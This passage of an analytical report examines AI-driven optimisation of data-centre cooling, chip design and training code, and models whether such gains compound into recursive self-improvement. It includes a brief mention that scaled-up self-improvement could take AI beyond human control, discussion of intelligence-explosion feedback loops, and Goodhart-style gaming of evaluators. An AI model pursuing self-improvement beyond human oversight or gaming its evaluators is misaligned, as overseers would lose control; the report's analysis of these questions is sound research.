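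In their second study, Jadhav and Liu compared the plant's water flow with the minimum that physics allows. They estimated possible savings of about 505 megawatt-hours a year, six times as much. That is 27.8% of the cooling energy, but only about 0.5% of Frontier's total energy use. Pumping less water would by itself save 20.4% of the cooling energy. The rest would come from letting the water get 2.5°C warmer on average, which saves energy in the tower fans, the largest consumer in the model.

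The 27.8% saving depends on pump power growing with the cube of the flow. If it grew only with the square, the saving would fall to 21.3%. The abstract's figure of 2.9 times as much water as necessary is also doubtful, because the body of the study gives a median of 1.5 times, which fits the reported average flows better.

*Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* (2026), from the same group, builds on both studies. Neither set of savings comes from a test on the real plant.

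### Live plants and simulations

Ullah and colleagues looked at 28 studies of methods for controlling data centres, including how they schedule computing jobs as well as how they cool the servers:

| Where the researchers tested the method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Simulation or replayed records only | 18 |
| Physical test system or field trial | 2 |
| Working data centre | 3 |
| Analysis or measurement without an active controller | 5 |

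Simulation-only studies made up 64% of the 28 studies in the sample, with a 95% interval of 46–82%. The few results from working data centres were mostly about cooling and came mainly from the companies that run them. These companies may also have unpublished results. None of the studies counted water use, although Meta reported it for its pilot.

One person classified the studies from their abstracts, which can be misleading. For example, the abstract of *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* describes case studies on "a real-world data center cooling system", but the 4.09% saving comes from a simulation that Zhang and colleagues had adjusted to match a real data centre. The simulation's predictions of total cooling power were off by 1.86% on average, nearly half the saving, though some of this error would cancel when comparing two controllers.

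Operators have also become more cautious. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute the decline mainly to growing awareness that AI can introduce new kinds of failure and that its decisions are hard to understand.

A deployment from October 2026 avoids this risk by leaving control to people. Aligned Data Centers is introducing Prism, a system from Phaidra, across its sites, as Salivio reports in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (2026). Prism reads sensor data and manuals, looks for early signs of faults and advises staff in plain language, but it can't change any settings.

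NTT Data and the air-conditioning company Daikin plan to test a system that predicts how hot the servers will get and adjusts the cooling itself, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. They announced the trial before its start in July 2026, so they had no measured savings to report.

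## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The percentage gains in the earlier sections cannot be compared directly. The smallest, 0.7%, is a share of all of Google's computing, and the largest, 40%, is a share of the cooling energy at one site. The table shows what each figure measures.

| Case | What the search varies | What scores a candidate | Time per evaluation | Baseline | Gain | Percentage of what | Delay before a training run benefits |
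|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μTransfer on BERT | Training settings | Loss of a small model | One small training run | Well-tuned existing settings | 2.8% | Loss of the large model | None |
| Karpathy's agent on nanochat | Training code | Bits per byte after a short run | About 5 minutes | Karpathy's hand-tuned code | 11% | Time to train a model as good as GPT-2 | None |
| AlphaEvolve, job scheduling | Rule for choosing a machine | Data-centre simulator | Not published | Rule already in use | 0.7% | Google's computing resources | Until deployment |
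| AlphaEvolve, tile sizes | Rule for choosing tile sizes | Running time on real TPUs | Not published | Experts' rule | 23% | Speed of one kernel | Days |
| AlphaChip on Trillium | Positions of macros | Estimated wire length, congestion and density | Roughly 1 second | Engineers' layouts | 6.2% | Wire length in 25 blocks | More than a year |
| OpenAI's models on Jalapeño | Circuit code | Correctness checks and PPA | Not published | Engineers' circuits | 10–13% | Cell area of two units | No direct benefit |
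| Google's cooling advice, 2016 | Cooling settings | Predicted PUE | Not published | Same site without the advice | 40% | Cooling energy | None, if electricity is scarce |
| Two commercial buildings | Cooling settings | Predicted energy use | Under 5 minutes for up to 100,000 candidates | Tuned rules | 9–13% | Chiller-plant energy | Not an AI site |
| Meta's airflow control | Airflow | Simulator | Not published | Simple rule | 20% | Supply-fan energy | None, if electricity is scarce |
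| Two server rooms in China | Fans and water valves | Values learned from old records | No trials during training | Old controllers | 14–21% | Energy of the cooling units | Not an AI site |

The time for AlphaChip is an estimate from *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Training on the 45-nanometre Ariane took 36 hours for 400 rounds of 256 layouts each, which averages about 1.3 seconds per layout with 256 processes running in parallel.

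The delays differ even more than the gains. A developer can use a better learning rate in the next training run, but a better circuit is of no use until the chip is built. OpenAI's team made major changes to Jalapeño up to the day in 2025 when it froze the RTL code, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and the first systems are due at the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that the chip isn't designed for training, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia. Jalapeño can help with training only indirectly, for instance by processing customers' requests and so freeing other chips for training.

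### Every task has an automatic evaluator

All ten cases have a score to optimise, partly because a search loop can't run without one and engineers don't try it on problems that lack one. TasteVal is a better test of how much the score matters, because it withheld the score on four tasks, and the model's compute multiplier fell by about half.

The tile-size rule fits the pattern best. A program times each candidate on a real chip, and nobody has to judge the result because every candidate gives the correct product. The server rooms in China fit worst, because Zhan and colleagues could only estimate the value of settings missing from the old records.

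People also still have to decide what an automatic evaluator should measure. Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a division of labour in which a person defines "what" and the system works out "how". They could set up most of their 50 or so mathematical problems within hours, whereas the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* needed many months. Some of the difference probably comes from the problems. One of the quick ones was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping, which a program can count. The experts in the other study often discovered a missing constraint only when AlphaEvolve returned an answer that broke it.

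### Results hold only as far as the proxy does

AlphaChip is the clearest example, since its proxy cost barely predicts the timing of the finished chip among layouts where that cost is already low. The individual parts of the cost are no better as predictors. When any two of the UC San Diego team's 30 test layouts were compared, the one with shorter estimated wires also had shorter routed wires only about 68% of the time. Giving wire length more weight in the cost might therefore not help much.

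*Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) checked three of AlphaChip's shortcuts, such as grouping the standard cells into clusters, and found that they saved a lot of time without making the feedback much worse. This and the earlier finding can both be true, although they seem to disagree. A rough estimate of wire length may be close to an exact one, even though an exact one is a poor guide to timing.

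The tile-size rule fits this pattern worst, because its evaluator measures running time directly. The scheduling rule is an intermediate case, because its evaluator was a simulator but measurements in Google's data centres later confirmed the result.

In data-centre cooling, a proxy can be accurate without helping to save energy. The networks that Luo and colleagues trained on old records could predict energy use, but their predictions hardly changed when the cooling settings did. Ullah and colleagues complain that studies of data-centre forecasting rarely measure how much energy the forecasts save.

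Developers can sometimes improve a proxy, as when they use μP to copy settings from a small model to a large one. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the result even on the one measure they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures give the language model more varied examples to build on.

### Conventional methods often match learned ones

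Macro placement fits this pattern best. For its second study, the UC San Diego team improved simulated annealing with an idea from 1994. The team ran 80 copies of the search and, nine times during the run, replaced them all with copies of the best eight. Population-based training does much the same with neural networks. The new version used a quarter as many processor threads as the old one, and its final cost-function values were 9% lower on average across three designs.

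Annealing beat AlphaChip with far less computing, and its lead was not due to luck. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, the worst of ten annealing runs produced shorter wires than the best of nine AlphaChip runs trained from scratch.

When the team enlarged Google's version of Ariane from 133 macros to 532, annealing's lead over pre-trained AlphaChip in estimated wire length shrank slightly, from 14% to 12%. But AlphaChip took 189 hours on the larger design, while annealing took 10.

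The two commercial buildings fit the pattern least well, because the learned controller beat well-tuned rules in a careful test. However, the old controller followed fixed rules, so some of the saving may come from searching for good settings rather than from learning. An optimiser with an ordinary physical model, which the test didn't include, might have achieved that part of the saving too.

The better method for tuning hyperparameters may depend on whether good settings are familiar or unusual. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) compared a language model with the search algorithm CMA-ES at tuning XGBoost, which makes predictions with many decision trees. CMA-ES did slightly better on average because it could find unusual combinations that the language model would not have suggested. According to the paper, the language model's knowledge is likely to be more useful for fine-tuning other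 language models, because that knowledge already covers how some of the settings interact.

The results on Karpathy's training script were closer to a tie, and the prompt may have held the agent back. Ferreira and colleagues scored every method only on bits per byte, but they instructed the code-editing agent to prefer a small improvement from deleting code to a large one from adding complexity. TPE had no such instruction. An agent that followed it would have passed up some of the gains the comparison was meant to measure.

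### Gains are large on a component and small on the whole

The tile-size rule is again the best example because Google reported both figures, 23% for the kernel and 1% for Gemini's training. The saving from Google's cooling advice shrinks similarly, from 40% of cooling energy to about 1.6% of the site's total, but the second figure is calculated rather than reported. In Jalapeño, the percentages already shrink within the chip. ServeTheHome lists a 56% improvement in PPA for one kind of multiplication and a 10% reduction in the area of the matrix unit. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to calculate the multiplier's share of the unit's area.

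Karpathy's 11% fits this pattern worst because it applies to the whole training run. The learning rate affects every step of training, so p in Amdahl's law is 1 and the whole run gets the full gain. The same is true of the other settings that govern how a model learns. But a training run is only part of a laboratory's work, and final runs used less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

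The choice of component limits the overall gain more than the choice of search method does, whether or not that method uses machine learning. An engineer who made the same kernel 23% faster by hand would also have cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

### Specialised systems and general language models

TPE needs only a list of settings with their ranges, and no prior training. AlphaChip needs a netlist, a cost function and, for best results, a collection of earlier blocks. The controller in the commercial buildings needed 59 human-written rules and months of data from its own operation. All of these inputs are hard to reuse for a different kind of problem.

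AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator and a starting program, which can be very crude. The engineer can explain the rest in ordinary language, and the model's training already covers a good deal of programming and hardware. The same system could therefore work on job scheduling, kernels, circuits and compilers.

A general system can also beat a specialised one at the task the specialised one was built for. DeepMind built AlphaTensor, a reinforcement-learning system, solely to find faster ways to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve later improved on the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix, though some of those methods came from other researchers. AlphaTensor's one remaining advantage is a method for 4 × 4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaEvolve's, but it works only in binary arithmetic.

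TPE and simulated annealing don't improve when a new language model comes out, and AlphaChip improves only if someone retrains or redesigns it. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does better with stronger models, but that its predecessor FunSearch, which also uses a language model, got no benefit from larger ones.

The experiments on Karpathy's script suggest that the benefit depends on how much the model is free to change:

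| What the language model does | Qwen 0.8B | Qwen 27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests values for 14 settings | 0.9908 | 0.9904 | not tested | not tested |
| Rewrites the whole script | 0.9910 | 0.9814 | 0.9826 | 0.9770 |
| Helps CMA-ES (Centaur) | 0.9766 | 0.9763 | 0.9767 | 0.9739 |

Lower scores are better. A larger Qwen model helped a lot with rewriting the script and hardly at all with the other two jobs. The effect of moving from the larger Qwen to Opus 4.6 is less certain, because the difference of 0.0044 for rewriting is only about 1.4 standard errors, with three runs each. All four models are now old, so the table can't show how well today's models would do.

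**Combinations.** The best average score in that study came from a combination, Centaur with Opus 4.6. Ferreira and colleagues built Centaur on CMA-ES, even though TPE did slightly better on its own, because TPE's probability curves are hard to describe to a language model in words. The language model's exact share of the trials mattered less than keeping that share from growing too large. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen scored between 0.9746 and 0.9763 when it handled anything from 10% to 50% of the trials, and did badly only at 80%.

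Google's compiler project divided the work more clearly, with the language model writing the rule and Vizier choosing the numbers in it. This was much faster than having the language model do both. It is probably the better design for most problems, since each method does the part that the other does badly.

Chip layout may benefit in the same way. Google's current AlphaChip code can use DREAMPlace, a conventional placement program, to position the clusters of standard cells. The UC San Diego team left this option off to test the claims in the original paper, so its results don't show how well the combination works.

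For job scheduling, AlphaEvolve used a language model to write a few lines of ordinary code, which Borg now runs without calling a language model. A laboratory can therefore use a compute-intensive general model once and get a specialised program that uses little compute and runs for years. This works less well for a cooling plant, where a controller has to keep learning as the equipment and the weather change.

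## How much these gains feed back into AI progress

Some writers treat systems like these as early evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* opens with the sentence "Recursive self-improvement is already here." Woodside's *Examples of AI Improving AI* collects 39 cases for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and was last updated in October 2023. Woodside notes that some authors have warned that "recursive self-improvement", if scaled up, could take AI beyond human control.

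Getting from a list of examples to a process that accelerates takes four claims:

1. AI systems do some of the work of improving AI.
2. The improvements make those same systems better at this work.
3. AI's share of the work grows until people no longer set the pace.
4. Improvements don't become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.

### From examples to a loop

The cases in the earlier sections show that AI does some of the work of developing AI. It is less clear whether the improvements feed back into the system that made them. Of the ten most recent entries in Woodside's list, three are about writing better prompts, and only two describe a model whose output helps to train a new model. The list also omits the size of each gain, so a trivial gain counts as much as a large one.

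Most of the specialised systems, such as TPE and the cooling controllers, don't form a feedback loop. The clearest exception is AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule. Gemini wrote the rule, the rule shortened Gemini's training, and a later Gemini can write the next rule. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said that improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, sees a similar loop in hardware. In Novikov and colleagues' 2026 update on AlphaEvolve, he calls the system's circuit edit an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies".

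*Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* accepts that current systems need people to make them work, and that this slows the whole process down. The post expects AI's share of the improvements to start small, then reach 60%, 90%, 98% and 99.5%, until people drop out entirely. If these were shares of the working time, and AI needed no time for its part, Amdahl's law would give the following limits:

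| AI's share of the work | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 50 times |
| 99.5% | 200 times |

Most of the possible speed-up comes from automating the last few per cent of the work. A laboratory could automate more than half of its work and still move only two or three times as fast, so early examples are weak evidence of how fast it would eventually move.

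### Three of Google's gains combined

Google's best documented infrastructure gains are small. A 1% saving in training time lets the same chips do about 1% more training. A 1.6% saving in energy helps only where a site can't get more electricity, and only if Google buys extra chips to use the power saved.

| Gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0.7% more computing from better job scheduling | 1.007 |
| 1% less training time from better tile sizes | 1/0.99 ≈ 1.010 |
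| 1.6% less energy from better cooling | 1/0.984 ≈ 1.016 |
| All three | 1.034 |

Together, these gains are worth about 3.4% more training. This figure is generous because the 1.6% from cooling assumes that a 2016 test at one site would work equally well everywhere, and Google's data centres have less cooling energy left to save today. A similar cut at Google's current PUE would save 1.2%, which brings the total down to 3.0%. Where electricity isn't the limit, the total is 1.7%.

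If OpenAI could get 3.4% more out of the roughly $50 billion it has committed to computing for 2026, the extra would still be worth about $1.7 billion. But a company can make a gain that valuable without releasing its next model much sooner.

### How many days a gain is worth

Suppose some quantity, such as the computing power used to train leading models, grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it has grown by g^t. A one-off gain of f therefore moves a developer forward by the time t at which g^t = f:

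t = ln f / ln g

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). At that rate, Google's three gains are equivalent to ln 1.034 / ln 5 ≈ 0.021 years of growth, or about seven and a half days. Epoch AI's 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth gives a range of about seven to nine days.

| One-off gain | Factor | Time gained at fivefold growth |
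|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling and tile sizes only | 1.017 | 4 days |
| All three of Google's gains | 1.034 | 7–8 days |
| Karpathy's agent on nanochat | 1.12 | 26 days |
| A doubling | 2 | 5.2 months |

The nanochat figure is the largest of the actual gains, but it comes from a small model, and a leading laboratory's code probably has fewer oversights left to correct.

Better algorithms also drive progress by getting more out of the same training compute, so total progress is faster than growth in compute alone, and each gain saves less time. If algorithms improved threefold a year, for example, g would be 15 and Google's gains would save four and a half days. The same gains would save more time if growth in compute slowed down. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the 3.4% would save 13 days.

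The formula also treats the 3.4% as a one-time gain. Google found the three gains over about nine years. Combined gains of the same size every year would raise growth from fivefold to 5.17-fold. That difference would add up over time, but it is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate.

Spending explains far more of the growth in training compute than these optimisations do. *Trends in AI* puts the rise in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 5/3.5 ≈ 1.4 for cheaper computing. This is close to the 1.49-fold annual improvement in chip performance per dollar reported on the same page. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for ln 3.5 / ln 5, or 78%, of the growth. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusion for the period since 2010.

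OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which efficient chips lead to better models and products, whose revenue pays for the next generation of chips. That loop could be much stronger than the technical one, but it depends on customers and investors as well as on AI's ability to improve AI.

### A growth model

Days gained are a poor measure of a gain that helps to produce further gains. Economists have a standard model of research for this problem:

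dS/dt = S^(1−β) · R^λ

S is software efficiency. If S doubles, a developer needs half as much computing for the same result. R is research input, the amount of work that goes into finding improvements. The exponent λ describes how well research effort adds up, and it is usually below 1 because two teams working at the same time may run the same experiment. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

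Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate = R^λ / S^β

If R stays the same, the growth rate falls as S rises, because the easy improvements are gone. A laboratory has to keep adding researchers to keep up the pace. Suppose R grows at a steady rate n. The growth rate of S can stay constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

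growth rate = (λ/β) · n = r · n

The returns parameter r = λ/β is therefore the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, so it can be estimated by comparing the two. If research input in some field doubled three times in ten years while efficiency doubled four times, r would be about 1.3.

Now suppose AI does all the research. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, so R = c·S for some constant c. The growth rate becomes

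growth rate = c^λ · S^(λ−β)

It rises with S only if λ is greater than β, or r > 1. If r = 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and if r < 1 it slows down, even though AI is doing everything. The table starts each case with a first doubling that takes 12 months, with β = 0.5 and λ between 0.4 and 0.6:

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 12 months | 12.9 | 15.8 | 22.4 |
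| r = 1.0 | 12 months | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| r = 1.2 | 12 months | 11.2 | 9.1 | 6.4 |

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If this pattern held, infinitely many doublings would take 15 years in total, and efficiency would then be infinite. That is impossible, so r has to fall below 1 at some point as software approaches its limits.

A tool that multiplies research input by a constant k multiplies the growth rate by k^λ and does not change r. If all research input rose by Google's 3.4%, with λ = 0.6, software would improve about 2% faster at first. In a laboratory whose research input otherwise grows at a steady rate n, this effect fades because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. In the long run, growth returns to r·n and efficiency stays at k^r times what it would have been, or 4.1% higher with r = 1.2.

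AlphaChip, TPE and the cooling controllers are tools of this kind. They could become ten times as good without creating a compounding loop. Such a loop requires AI to do a large and growing part of the research itself and to get better at it with each generation. Among these cases, that is plausible only for general language models.

### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms and training code. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them. The loops differ greatly in how long an improvement takes to reach the AI that made it.

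Among software improvements, a faster kernel can go into use within days, but a new training method has to wait for the next training run. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach this limit around 2027.

**Chip design.** OpenAI's Jalapeño chip was designed exceptionally fast, but its first deployment is planned for the end of 2026, about 22 months after the first RTL code.

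A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, and a chip factory also takes years. None of the documented cases speeds up this construction. Better cooling comes closest, since it lets operators fit more chips into a site with a fixed power supply.

Delays limit how often a gain can compound. Suppose a round of software improvement takes six months, a round of chip design takes two years, and each round brings a 10% gain. Over six years, twelve software rounds would compound to a factor of 3.1, and three chip rounds to a factor of 1.33. Each chip round would need a 46% gain to match the software total.

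Chip companies can start work on a new generation before the previous one is finished, and the TPUs with AlphaChip layouts taped out roughly 13 months apart. This brings new chips out more often but doesn't shorten the feedback loop, because a chip must be running in a data centre before it can help train the model that designs its successor.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that the slower loops could still accelerate AI progress if the software loop stalled. The acceleration would start more gradually, giving people more time to notice it. Whether AI progress could speed up abruptly depends mainly on the software loop, and therefore on its value of r.

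### Estimates of r

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that r may well be above 1. They rely on studies of fields such as computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles), which found that doubling the research effort generally more than doubled efficiency.

In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle value of 1.2. Spreading the probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1, in which case the software loop would accelerate.

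The data behind such estimates are weak. The two machine-learning measurements cover only ten years for computer vision and four for reinforcement learning. All four fields are also much narrower than AI research as a whole, and a program that recognises photographs with half the computation isn't necessarily better at planning an experiment.

On the other hand, counting copies may understate the effect of better software. If each new generation is also more intelligent, doubling S more than doubles R. For instance, if R grew as S^1.5, the loop would accelerate as long as r was above 0.67.

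A more basic problem is that computing power grew alongside research effort throughout the period the studies cover. A researcher in 2020 had far more chips than one in 2012. Some of the progress the studies attribute to more researchers may have come from more experiments, which a software loop running on a fixed number of chips could not provide.

### Compute as a limit

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. An automated laboratory could generate ideas for a million experiments but have enough chips to run only a few hundred. How much this limits progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists express as the *elasticity of substitution*. If the elasticity is above 1, a laboratory with enough thinking can do without more experiments. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually caps progress.

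The table gives the result of increasing the amount of thinking while computing stays fixed, if both matter equally at the start:

| Elasticity | Research output with 10 times the thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |

The rows give fairly similar results at a tenfold increase but very different ceilings, so it is hard to tell which row is right using data from laboratories whose staff and computing grew at similar rates.

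In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing, using data on research staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models. The first counts all research computing alike, and in it thinking and computing can replace each other. The second assumes that useful experiments have to be about as large as the leading AI models of the time. Under that assumption, thinking can't replace computing, and an automated laboratory would soon be limited by how many experiments it could run.

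The two models differ mainly in how large an experiment must be to be useful. If experiments must be run at the scale of a leading model, very few are possible. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's whole research computing budget for 2024 would have paid for only about ten repeats of its final training runs. If small experiments are enough, better software reduces the computing each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them each year.

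Suppose that in the growth model thinking and computing contribute equally, with an elasticity of 1, so that R is proportional to the square root of their product. If better software provides more thinking but no more experiments, doubling S raises R by only 41%, and the loop accelerates only if r is above 2. If doubling S also halves the computing each experiment needs, R doubles and the threshold is 1 again. With r = 1.2, the loop slows down in the first case and speeds up in the second.

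Research on hyperparameters gives some support to both sides. Yang and colleagues tuned a language model with 6.7 billion parameters by experimenting on one with 40 million, so large experiments aren't always necessary. But settings carry over less reliably to deeper networks and longer training, and human researchers took years to make them carry over at all. A new training idea may also work on small models but fail on large ones for reasons nobody yet understands.

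Davidson, among others, replies that capable AI would also waste less computing. It could choose better experiments, stop bad ones early and write code with fewer errors. TasteVal supports this, since Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' results with less than half as much computing. But in Epoch AI's test, agents used some of their computing on nearly identical runs.

The leading developers' computing power has also grown quickly enough to hide the problem so far. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than total chip production by increasing their share of the world's AI chips. Within a few years, their share may be so large that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. Investment in AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes.

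Growth would slow further if training runs stopped getting longer. Without the 1.4-fold yearly increase in training time, or more chips to compensate, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. AI would then have to find software improvements faster just to keep total progress at its present rate.

An accelerating loop also improves only what its evaluators measure. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. On the largest public design, AlphaChip scored best of any method on the measure it optimized, but its layout still had longer wires than the human expert's. An automated laboratory that trained each model to score well on a fixed set of tests could have the same problem on a much larger scale.

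### Evidence from inside the laboratories

The growth model can't show how much faster AI development has become, so researchers have tried to measure it. Public tests are of limited use for this. On CORE-Bench, which asks an AI system to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic argues that such tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, because only companies like itself have direct evidence.

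Test scores can rise faster without a feedback loop. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Much of that change came from a new training method that people invented. The index also has no natural unit, so a rise from 140 to 150 may be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 130 to 140.

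Output per employee is easier to count but often misleading. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers typically merged eight times as much code a day as they had in 2024. The State of AI points out that the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI.

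The estimates are smaller still when people consider the value of the extra work. In May 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, surveyed people about how AI tools had changed their work. At the median, they reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. One reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which tend to be worth less. Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027.

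An experiment would be more reliable than such guesses. METR has compared how long software developers take on tasks with and without AI, but METR (2026) reported in February that its newer data had become unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who remained had probably gained less from AI, so the results probably understated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not measure the time spent on each task when a developer ran several agents at once.

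### Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may share blind spots with the system whose work they rated.

The share of research work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is remarkable but doesn't measure how much faster research became. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude needed no time at all, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people still had to supervise the work, or larger, because Claude also helps with much of the other 74%.

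Deciding what to do next may be the harder part of research to hand over to AI. Anthropic tested this at deliberately chosen difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These percentages may not apply to routine decisions.

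According to Globaia's summary, METR estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly through help for human researchers, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

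METR's estimate is the best available evidence of a large effect, though it depends on which models are included. When METR added models from other laboratories, the estimate fell from 2 times to 1.4 times. The lower number is closer to the truth if Anthropic was catching up with its competitors in 2025, but too low if the competitors' earlier models were better adapted to the tests. The estimate also covers only tasks with clear goals, which language-model agents handle best.

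Even a speed-up of 1.4 times would be far larger than the 2% the growth model gives for Google's three infrastructure gains. If AI is now substantially speeding up its own development, most of the speed-up comes from language models that help researchers with everyday work, and very little from optimised chips and cooling plants.

But a single doubling of the pace can't show whether the feedback loop compounds. In the growth model with λ = 0.6, a one-off 3.2-fold increase in research input would also double the growth rate at first. An accelerating loop would keep raising the rate with each generation of models, without a matching rise in staff and computing. METR's comparison covers too short a time to distinguish between the two.

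Anthropic's own scenarios also leave the question open. In one, described by The Decoder, progress levels off, perhaps because energy or chips run short. In another, AI keeps making research more efficient while people choose its direction, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, AI develops its successors by itself. Anthropic considers a slowdown unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time.

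### Google DeepMind

A month after Anthropic's estimate, Google DeepMind gave a more cautious assessment of its own work in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The report adds that parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to organisational investment and more computing power.

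People steer 88% of the changes, which helps to explain how AI can write most of the code without speeding up the whole process. If the other 12% took no time and writing code were the laboratory's only work, the speed-up would be only 1.14 times under Amdahl's law. AI can also save time on the changes that people steer, so the speed-up could be larger.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links self-improvement to faster releases.

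The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The article defines recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve later ones. AutoML-style tuning from ten years ago would meet that definition, as would a chatbot that finds an error in a training script. The safety report applies a much stricter test: whether the whole process has become significantly faster. A company can also release models more often without progressing faster if each release contains smaller improvements.

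AI could be contributing a lot even if the trend is steady. In the growth model, improvements become harder to find, so software efficiency grows at a constant rate only if research input keeps rising. Larger teams and more computing used to provide that increase, but Google may now need AI's help to stay on the trend. To find out, Google would have to estimate how quickly Gemini would have improved without that help, and neither the safety report's steady index nor Kavukcuoglu's remark provides such an estimate.
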